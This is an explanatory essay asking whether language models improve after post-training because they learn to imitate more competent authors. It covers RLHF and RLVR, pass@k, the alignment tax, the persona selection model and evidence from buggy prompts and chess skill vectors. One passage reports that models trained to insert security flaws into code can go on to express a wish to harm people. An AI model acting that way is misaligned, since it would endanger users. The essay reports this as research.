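# Do language models improve after post-training because they imitate more competent authors?

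## Base models, post-training and the gains to be explained

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. During pre-training, the network processes large amounts of text from web pages, books and program code, and learns to predict how each passage continues. The result is a base model. During post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant or a system that reasons through mathematics problems. Models commonly score higher on reasoning and programming tests after post-training, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may teach skills that the base model lacked, or the base model may already have had most of the skill but seldom shown it.

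### Predicting the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes how probable every token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters to make the corpus as probable as possible. The objective contains no term for truth or quality, so an incorrect proof on a homework forum counts as much as a correct one in a textbook. A base model therefore learns to write like both kinds of author. The objective is still demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A network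 that continues such documents correctly needs some procedure for long multiplication.

To generate text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 0.5 turns them into 0.69 and 0.31, and temperature 0.2 turns them into 0.88 and 0.12. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Changing the temperature can therefore change a model's test score without changing its parameters.

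A prompt can move it much further. A base model has no separate channel for instructions. It treats the prompt as the beginning of a document and predicts the rest. The prompt conditions the model, which means that the model samples from p(continuation | prompt) instead of from all text. A bare arithmetic question might be the start of an exam paper, so the model may continue with another question. Adding "Solution:" after the question makes an answer far more likely. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Researchers call a prompt with worked examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot.

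### Three kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. OpenAI used it as the first step in making InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model built on the base model GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rate outputs, and the demonstration set had about 13,000 training prompts. Newer pipelines often take the responses from other language models.

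Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing model outputs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. The training signal in RLHF is therefore a prediction of what people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

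In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier scores the model's answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward r as 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average r over prompts and sampled answers. For mathematics, the verifier can compare a number with the known solution, and for code it can run tests.

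*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the method much of its fame. The learning signal comes from comparing answers to the same question. For each question, the software samples 16 answers and scores them. Each answer then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and only correctness is rewarded, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal from rewards.

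Developers often use these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR.

### One attempt and many

The usual score on a test of mathematics or programming is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k, which some researchers call coverage, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, again averaged over the problems.

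Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out the standard way to estimate it. They draw n samples for a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample batches that contain only failures. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(8, 5) = 56 all-failure batches among C(10, 5) = 252, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

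Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. If one model solves half of the problems every time and the other half never, and a second has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 5, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 97%. Real models can also solve many more problems when given more attempts. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

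That second figure overstates how useful Codex is as a tool, since somebody or something has to pick out the program that works. Pass@k is more useful as a measure of what a model can produce, though Yue and colleagues point to two problems. In mathematics, a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and such luck becomes more common with more attempts. With an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a claim that a model "can" solve something means little without the number of samples. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because variety among the samples helps only when there are many of them.

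### The expected cost and the reported gains

Much early post-training aimed to make models follow instructions, tell the truth and decline to help with harm. Developers had reason to fear that this would make models less capable, and called this loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. A result below zero means that the training improved capability, which is called a negative alignment tax. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also uses that phrase, in a study of rewarding each step of a mathematical solution instead of the final answer alone. Step-by-step feedback was safer and performed better, but the study compared two training methods rather than a model with its own base.

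After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and on translation from French to English. Mixing some of the pre-training objective into RLHF removed most of these declines. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Their preferences don't directly measure accuracy, though, and a better prompt for GPT-3 removed part of InstructGPT's advantage. With both models at full size, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

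OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that one way to think about its post-training procedure is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompting alone. The argument is that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, which left limited room to teach anything new. This is suggestive at best, since a small amount of training could still teach something important, and post-training's share of the budget has changed. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to produce, and post-training took about nine of those days, including repeated runs to tune the settings. Elapsed time is only a rough proxy for compute, but 2% no longer looks typical.

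A few months after OpenAI's post, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported gains on standard tests in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They applied RLHF to models of many sizes and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. The small models did much worse than their base versions. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than theirs on zero-shot tests and about equally well on few-shot tests, a result the paper called "alignment bonuses". TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the exception to the improvement. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the small models may have been at a disadvantage because they had collected the human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models.

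The difference between zero-shot and few-shot results matters because, if worked examples in the prompt already bring a base model level with its post-trained version, the training may have done much the same job as the examples, which is to make clear what sort of text should come next. A result on programming suggests the same. The Anthropic group took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained hardly any code. The 52-billion-parameter model improved on HumanEval at every k from 1 to 100, even after the group had tuned the temperature separately for each model and each k. But the gains were modest. When the group instead gave the code model, without RLHF, a prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and a couple of coding examples, its scores rose more than RLHF had raised them, across many values of k. The group guessed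 that RLHF had improved general instruction following, which would explain the results without appealing to hidden competence.

Later gains were much larger. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and raised its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers in each, more than five million answers in all. No prompt in the InstructGPT or Anthropic experiments produced a comparable gain, and better use of existing ability is a much less obvious explanation for a jump of this size than for the 2022 gains.

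Ettinger and colleagues published scores for each stage of training, which makes it possible to see what moves and what doesn't. These are for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
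| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Mathematics and safety scores both rose, exam knowledge hardly changed, and recall of facts rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning included mathematics problems and aimed to raise such scores, so the mathematics gain is not purely an alignment bonus. Some of what older models gained from post-training may also now come before it. A late stage of Olmo 3's next-token training used text that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, and the base model's composite mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during that stage.

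The tax has not gone away. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which readers like, performance dropped slightly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that produced the better safety score also caused the larger loss of general ability. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice, but the bonuses in Anthropic's larger models contradict this. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the trade-off as dependent on how researchers train and test models, which fits the evidence better.

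Post-training can lower scores, leave them unchanged or raise them a great deal, and any explanation of the gains must be consistent with all three outcomes. One possible explanation is that a base model learns from both careful and careless authors, so it already has competent ways of answering along with many poor ones. On this account, post-training adds little ability and raises scores mainly by making the competent ways more frequent.

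## The argument that base models imitate authors of mixed skill

The argument from mixed authors rests on four premises:

1. The pre-training corpus contains text by skilled authors and by careless ones.
2. A model predicts text better if it can tell from the earlier part of a passage what kind of author is writing.
3. An ordinary prompt contains few clues of this kind, so a base model often continues it the way a careless author would.
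4. Post-training makes competent ways of writing more frequent and adds little ability.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second follows from the pre-training objective. If a worked solution on a homework forum has already dropped a minus sign and misquoted a theorem, its next line is more likely than usual to contain another mistake, and a network that takes this into account will predict the text better. How much careless writing an ordinary prompt brings out depends on the model. Olmo 3's base model, which was trained on worked reasoning at a late stage, may produce less of it than GPT-3 did. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, because the first three could be true of a model that still learned a great deal in post-training.

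In this argument, a mode is a recognisable way of answering that a base model can use, such as a format, a strategy or an author's manner. A persona is a mode in which the model simulates an author or character with stable traits, including a level of skill. Mode selection is a change in how often a model uses each mode, without changing how accurate each mode is.

### A mixture of modes

Let x be a prompt, y an answer and m a mode. The probability that the model gives answer y is then

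p(y | x) = Σₘ wₘ p(y | x, m)

The weight wₘ is the probability that the model answers this prompt in mode m, and the weights sum to one. The other factor is the probability of y once the mode is fixed. If aₘ is the share of correct answers among those in mode m, the model's accuracy is

pass@1 = Σₘ wₘ aₘ

Suppose a base model has two modes. The competent mode has weight 0.3 and accuracy 0.8, and the careless mode has weight 0.7 and accuracy 0.2. Pass@1 is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Now suppose post-training raises the competent mode's weight to 0.95 without changing either mode's accuracy. Pass@1 roughly doubles, to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

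If the competent mode is at least as accurate as the careless one on every problem, mode selection alone can't take this model past 0.8, the score it would reach by always using the competent mode. A score of 0.85 would then mean that one of the modes had improved or a new one had appeared. But if the careless mode did better on some problems, a model that picked the better mode for each problem could score above 0.8.

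The prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. The odds of the competent mode start at 3 to 7. If the prompt also contains a line of tidy notation that a competent author is twice as likely to write as a careless one, the odds become 6 to 7, so the weight is 0.46 and pass@1 is 0.48. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.95 would require text about 44 times as likely under the competent mode as under the careless one.

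The same rule applies to the part of the answer the model has already written. If the first line is three times as likely under the careless mode as under the competent one, the competent mode's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.125, and the rest of the answer will probably be careless too. A single answer therefore tends to come from one mode instead of blending both.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model was imitating a careless author or hadn't learned the right answer. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have made the mistake on purpose or may not have known better. Like an author who makes the mistake on purpose, a base model imitating a careless writer can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. But Marks and colleagues suspect that when AI assistants miscount the letter r in "strawberry",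 the underlying model hasn't learned the right number. Making a model imitate competent authors more often won't correct errors that it also makes when imitating them.

### From "playing dumb" to the persona selection model

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, some users began to suspect that it was giving worse answers than it could. In one much-discussed case from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, a character called John kept failing to learn which strings of parentheses were balanced. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task, or it may have been continuing a story about a slow pupil, in which another failure was the most plausible next event. One user tried to find out by giving the task to characters described as mathematicians, and then to a calculator and a Python interpreter inside the story, neither of which would be expected to act like a slow pupil. The calculator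 seemed to help at first, but the errors continued, which suggests that the task really was difficult for GPT-3.

In another game, the prompt introduced Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers questions correctly. When asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, Hawking answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line, correcting him and giving the right number. So the model could produce the correct answer within a few lines of the wrong one. But it gave the wrong answer while writing as the smart character, which suggests that a clever character is not enough to get clever answers.

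GPT-3 also often answered absurd questions as if they were sensible. When the programmer Kevin Lacker asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that the model is "not trying to be right" and only predicts what the AI in the conversation would do. He added an introduction to the prompt describing a brilliant AI that replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a test of a longer version of this prompt, in which GPT-3 gave that reply to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible.

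The result shows that a prompt can bring out a distinction the model otherwise doesn't make. The word "brilliant" may not have caused the change, since the introduction also gave the model a new reply and examples of when to use it. The model also responded partly to wording. It treated "How do you spackle a wall?" as nonsense, probably because one of the examples asked how to "sporkle a morgle".

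The pseudonymous writer janus (2022), in *Simulators*, turned such observations into a general account. A model trained on prediction can simulate agents of any skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". It is trained to continue text realistically, which includes reproducing people's mistakes. On this account, a test score measures how a model performs with one prompt, and another prompt might produce better results. janus quotes a Reddit user who told the AI to simulate a supersmart version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. That single success could easily have been luck, because a second attempt with the original prompt might also have worked. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, extended the account to post-training, arguing that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, until it plays only a helpful, harmless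 and honest assistant. Alexander was writing about good behaviour, and applying his argument to test scores requires the further assumption that skill responds to training in the same way.

A few months after janus, Andreas (2022) argued more carefully for the premise about inference in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A language model is trained on text alone, without direct evidence of what the writers believed or intended. Andreas argues that it can still infer properties of the agent likely to have produced a passage, and that these inferences affect what it writes next. He supports this with a survey of findings on intentions, beliefs and goals, so whether models also infer skill needs to be tested separately.

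In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) turned the idea into practical advice for developers. He said that language models imitate training sets that contain a whole range of performance, so "You want to succeed, and you should ask for it." His suggestions included telling the model that it is a leading expert on the topic or to pretend it has an IQ of 120.

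Anthropic's persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is the fullest statement of the idea so far. It holds that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly interact with. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and list janus and Andreas among their predecessors. To predict the effects of training, they ask what sort of character would give the rewarded answer to a question, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This would explain why models that learn to insert security flaws into code can go on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who writes such code unasked is more likely to be malicious.

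Most of the essay is about character. A shorter version that Anthropic published alongside it comes closer to discussing test scores, since Marks and colleagues give "especially knowledgeable and helpful" as an example of what post-training can establish about the Assistant. But they don't claim that making the character knowledgeable gives the model any knowledge. The Assistant may intend to do what a knowledgeable person would do, while how well it does so is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities".

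The longer essay presents the capability argument as a common view among some AI developers. In its programming example, base models trained on both good and bad code can write good code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues report this view without endorsing it, and say that how far it is true is very poorly understood. As evidence for the view, they cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data. As evidence against it, they cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small models on hard chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

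Marks and colleagues reason that the less a model learns in post-training, the more completely personas should account for the assistant's behaviour. They don't argue that the choice of persona accounts for higher scores. They also expect the case for elicitation to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

### Strong, middle and weak versions

"Post-training selects what was already there" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not support another.

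In the strong version of the argument, the modes are personas. A base model makes avoidable mistakes because it simulates people who make them, and post-training makes it consistently simulate someone more capable. Since a persona's traits are linked, clues about the author's skill should affect accuracy even when they are unrelated to the problem. For example, spelling mistakes in a prompt should make the model's arithmetic worse. Training a model to answer chemistry questions well should also help with physics, because a person who is good at one is often good at the other.

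One participant in the 2020 discussions suggested giving the model two prompts, one with a smart character and one with a dumb one, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer as the problems get harder. The strong version implies a gap between the two probabilities on problems within the model's ability, which should close once the problems are too hard for even its best persona. If a model could reliably tell skilled authors from unskilled ones but its accuracy didn't change with the author's skill, the strong version would be wrong. A single failed prompt wouldn't refute it, because careless authors also claim to be experts, so the claim may be weak evidence of skill.

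In the middle version, the modes are formats and strategies, such as answering at once, working in steps or writing a short program, rather than simulated authors. Karpathy's slides show why these could matter so much. A person who writes that California has 53 times Alaska's population has looked up two figures, divided one by the other and checked the result, but the sentence contains none of that work. A model that imitates such sentences has to produce the number in one go. If it writes out the steps instead, it can spread the calculation over many tokens, and its accuracy may rise without any change in who seems to be writing. If this version is right, prompting a base model into the right format should recover much of the gain from post-training, and clues about the author should make little difference once the format is the same.

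Researchers can test the middle version by sorting answers into modes before and after training. With a prime marking the values after training, the change in pass@1 splits into two parts:

Σₘ (w′ₘ − wₘ) aₘ + Σₘ w′ₘ (a′ₘ − aₘ)

The first sum is the effect of mode selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the modes' accuracy. Suppose the model from the earlier example reaches an accuracy of 0.85 after training, with the competent mode at weight 0.95 and the careless mode's accuracy still 0.2. The competent mode's accuracy must then have risen to about 0.88. Mode selection contributed 0.39 of the total gain of 0.47, and improvement within the competent mode contributed 0.08. The middle version would be wrong if most of the gain came from the second sum.

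The result depends on how finely the researchers divide the modes. If they counted every distinct answer as its own mode, each mode would have an accuracy of either 0 or 1, and any gain would count as selection. For this to be a real test, they have to define the modes before they see which answers are right.

The weak version in effect allows for that extreme case and doesn't require modes in any interesting sense. In this version, post-training only concentrates probability on answers already in the base model's support, meaning answers it produces often enough to be found within a stated number of samples. One way to concentrate probability is sharpening, which shifts it toward the answers that are already most probable. If the base model that is right 38% of the time spreads its errors on a problem evenly over ten wrong answers, squaring the probability of each complete answer and rescaling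 raises the probability of the correct one to 0.79. This is slightly more than the 0.77 from mode selection, so a higher score alone can't distinguish sharpening from mode selection. But if all the errors are the same wrong answer, the same calculation lowers the probability of the correct one to 0.27.

To refute the weak version, one would look for problems that the post-trained model often solves but the base model never solves within the agreed number of samples. Suppose the limit is 1,000 samples and the base model fails every time. Its chance of success per sample is then probably below 0.3%, since a 0.3% chance would produce at least one success 95% of the time. If the post-trained model solves the same problem half the time, post-training has raised the chance of success more than 160-fold. Such a result would also count against the other versions, unless the competent mode was so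 rare that 1,000 samples missed it.

### Predicting authors and matching them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training objective doesn't limit a model to the ability of the most capable people it learned from, although the word "imitation" suggests such a limit. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its primes. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened in their experiment, but a network would need to predict what was going to happen. Better prediction therefore continues to improve the training score even after the network has surpassed the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any GPT gets this far. He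 grants that none will factor large numbers this way and that GPT-4 was still less capable than people in many respects.

Some commenters accepted that the training objective rewards improvement beyond human ability, but thought the title claimed too much because a network can be trained to predict and still work internally by something like simulation. One of them added that the question mattered little in practice by 2024, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and with RLHF. The question still matters for an argument about base models because it bears on how much ability post-training can draw on.

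Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with the argument from mixed authors, because it concerns what a base model could do rather than what it does by default. He gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. When she plays that person, she makes those mistakes, though she may not be prone to them herself. Similarly, a network that gets better at predicting careless authors will reproduce their errors more faithfully when the prompt points to such an author. janus also notes that a smarter system can still predict stupid ones.

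Under the mixture formula, a mode's accuracy need not match that of any real author. It can be lower, because the network has to produce in a single pass what the author may have revised for days. It may also be higher. janus argues that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by everything the data jointly imply about the world, not by the most capable person in the dataset.

The actress creates a harder problem for mode selection, because her skill at reading people doesn't show in any line she speaks. A network might likewise have abilities that it uses only to predict authors and that none of its modes display. Post-training could create a new way of answering that uses such an ability. The score might then rise above the accuracy of every mode the base model had (above 0.8 in the running example), even though the ability dated from pre-training. A gain of that size would rule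 out mode selection as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't prove that post-training had taught the model the ability.

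## Do base models match the skill of the text they continue?

The argument from mixed authors needs a base model to pick up signs of an author's competence and then write at the same level. Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.7 that a careful programmer is writing. Careful programmers put a bug in 2% of their functions and careless ones in 20%. After one buggy function, the probability of a careful programmer is

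0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.014 / 0.074 = 0.19

A second bug lowers it to 0.02. A clean function changes it much less, because careless programmers also write mostly clean functions. One clean function raises 0.7 only to 0.74, and it takes about eleven to offset one bug.

The estimate affects what the model writes next. Before any bug, the next function has a 7.4% chance of containing one. After one bug, the chance is 16.6%, and further bugs can't raise it above 20%, the careless programmer's rate. If the model infers skill, bugs in the text should therefore lead it to write more bugs of every kind that careless programmers make, up to a ceiling.

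A model may also make errors after errors in its prompt for other reasons. It may copy the pattern in the prompt, in which case it should repeat the same mistake. The error may be in the answer that the model has to complete, so that even an excellent continuation fails. Or the prompt may be so unlike the training data that the model's predictions get worse in general.

### Bugs in the prompt

Chen and colleagues ran an early test on Codex, which counts as a base model because it was trained only to predict text and code. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, such as one with an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Each prompt showed Codex three solved problems, with either all correct or all buggy solutions, followed by a different, unsolved problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger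 for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. This fits the premise that an ordinary prompt doesn't bring out a base model's best work. But correct examples may help for reasons unrelated to the author's skill, such as by showing what a finished solution looks like.

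Chen and colleagues doubted that the strangeness of the buggy prompts mattered much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. Copying is harder to rule out, since we can't tell from a pass rate whether an off-by-one error in the prompt led to another off-by-one error or to something else. In *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) attributed the Codex result to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data. They also point out that larger models still did better in absolute terms, which makes the widening gap less striking than it sounds. If buggy examples lowered every model's score by a fifth, a model that scores 10% would lose two points and one that scores 50% would lose ten.

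Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a far larger drop. To build a test called buggy-HumanEval, they took correct solutions, replaced one operator with its opposite (a plus with a minus, for example) and cut each program off somewhere after the change. The models had to write the rest. The table gives pass@1 in percent for two sizes each of CodeGen and InCoder, two families of code models:

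| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a bug | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| InCoder 1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

The models would have done better with no beginning than with one that contained a single wrong operator. The bug is part of the program that the model has to finish, which explains this result more simply than imitation of a careless author does. When Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen 2B's failures, they found that in 90% of cases the model hadn't reacted to the bug, and its common completions stayed the same. Those completions would have worked with the original operator but fail with the altered one. If the model were imitating a careless author, its completions should have changed.

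Dinh and colleagues also ran an automatic repair tool on the finished programs. For CodeGen 2B, 23.6% of the programs with a buggy beginning then passed, against 27.7% of those with a correct one. For the smaller CodeGen, the figures were 22.5% and 22.2%. The second figure in each pair is so low because the tool broke many correct programs. The gap almost vanished once the tool could fix the operator, so the code that the models had added was probably about as good in both cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tool may also have fixed some mistakes that the models had added. And on a second dataset, built from real contest submissions with subtler bugs, a gap of 4.7% to 19.4% remained for CodeGen 2B after repair.

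Models can reproduce bugs without seeing any in the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code up to the line before each bug. They checked whether the next line each model wrote resembled the buggy version or the later fix. The models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, 149 against 151 on average. About 44% of the models' bugs, and 83% of GPT-4o's, were identical to the historical ones. A model could do this without inferring anything about the programmer, since it may have memorised the old version of the file, or the mistake may be the most natural thing to write at that point.

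*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) gives some support to the idea of natural slips. Code models, including the StarCoder2 family, tended to generate bugs rather than fixes even when the fix had appeared more often in their training data. StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved much alike. So even without any sign that the author is careless, a base model can write worse code than it has learned to write. This complicates the argument from mixed authors, because selecting a careful author wouldn't necessarily remove a slip that careful authors also make.

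### Errors in the context of newer models

The newer experiments use many more kinds of task, and some examine the errors themselves. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models and found that performance fell by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. They also counted the changes needed to turn the structure of the old reasoning into that of the new, and found that the new errors resembled the old ones, as expected if the models were copying. The effect persisted even when a model received outside feedback or had successfully checked the earlier work.

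*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect over long tasks. A model's accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further when the researchers inserted more errors into the record of its previous answers. Larger models were still affected. A model would behave roughly this way if each error lowered its estimate of the author's skill, but also if it copied the share of mistakes in its record. The researchers suggest a link to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt.

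Repairing an error seems to work differently. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Success fell by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, which recovered much better than the rest. Larger models did better here, but size didn't remove the effect of a long record of errors, so it is risky to treat every loss after an error as the same phenomenon.

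A model's accuracy on a problem doesn't always predict how well it will do when the context contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports an experiment in which models attempted each problem 50 times, with and without wrong answers in the context. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.30 after two wrong answers of its own and about zero after ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher correlation of 0.73 after two wrong answers.

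The models in that experiment were all post-trained, so the results provide little evidence about whether base models match an author's skill. They do show that bad context still affects models after post-training. Skill inference can explain this. If post-training raised the initial probability of a careful author from 0.7 to 0.99, three bugs would still lower it to 0.09. Copying can explain it just as easily, and only copying naturally explains the structural resemblance that Cheng and colleagues found.

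### Player strength in chess

Skill can be studied more directly in chess, because online games list the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of strength. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network to predict the next character in 16 million game records. The networks received no rules and no other text, yet 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal.

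Karvonen then tested whether the network represented the players' skill. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Such probes were right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on a network with random weights, so a good part of the information came from training. The task was fairly easy because it excluded players rated in between. A probe that estimated the rating itself had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

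A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Karvonen also intervened. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and obtained a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the network play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He had each version play 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated at around 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table shows win rates in percent, with draws counted as half a win:

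| Network and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After a random opening, the larger network won 2.6 times as often with the vector as without it. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network continues to play weakly. His probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The network could play these positions better, and changing its activations brought out some of that ability. The openings were random in both conditions, so the quality of the opening moves doesn't explain the improvement.

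Karvonen tried several settings for the intervention and reported the best, which probably overstates the gains a little. Adding the vector might also improve play for reasons unrelated to any estimate of the players' skill. The large losses from subtracting it are weaker evidence than the gains, since it is easy to make a network worse, although more than 98% of the model's moves remained legal.

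In normal games, the vector raised the larger network's win rate by less than three points. Karvonen's explanation is that the network was already playing about as well as it could, because the players in its training data had an average rating of 1690, above its own ability. If this also holds for text, getting a model to imitate a better author will produce large gains only where the context would otherwise make it perform well below its ability. An ordinary exam question may or may not do this.

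### Labels for quality and source

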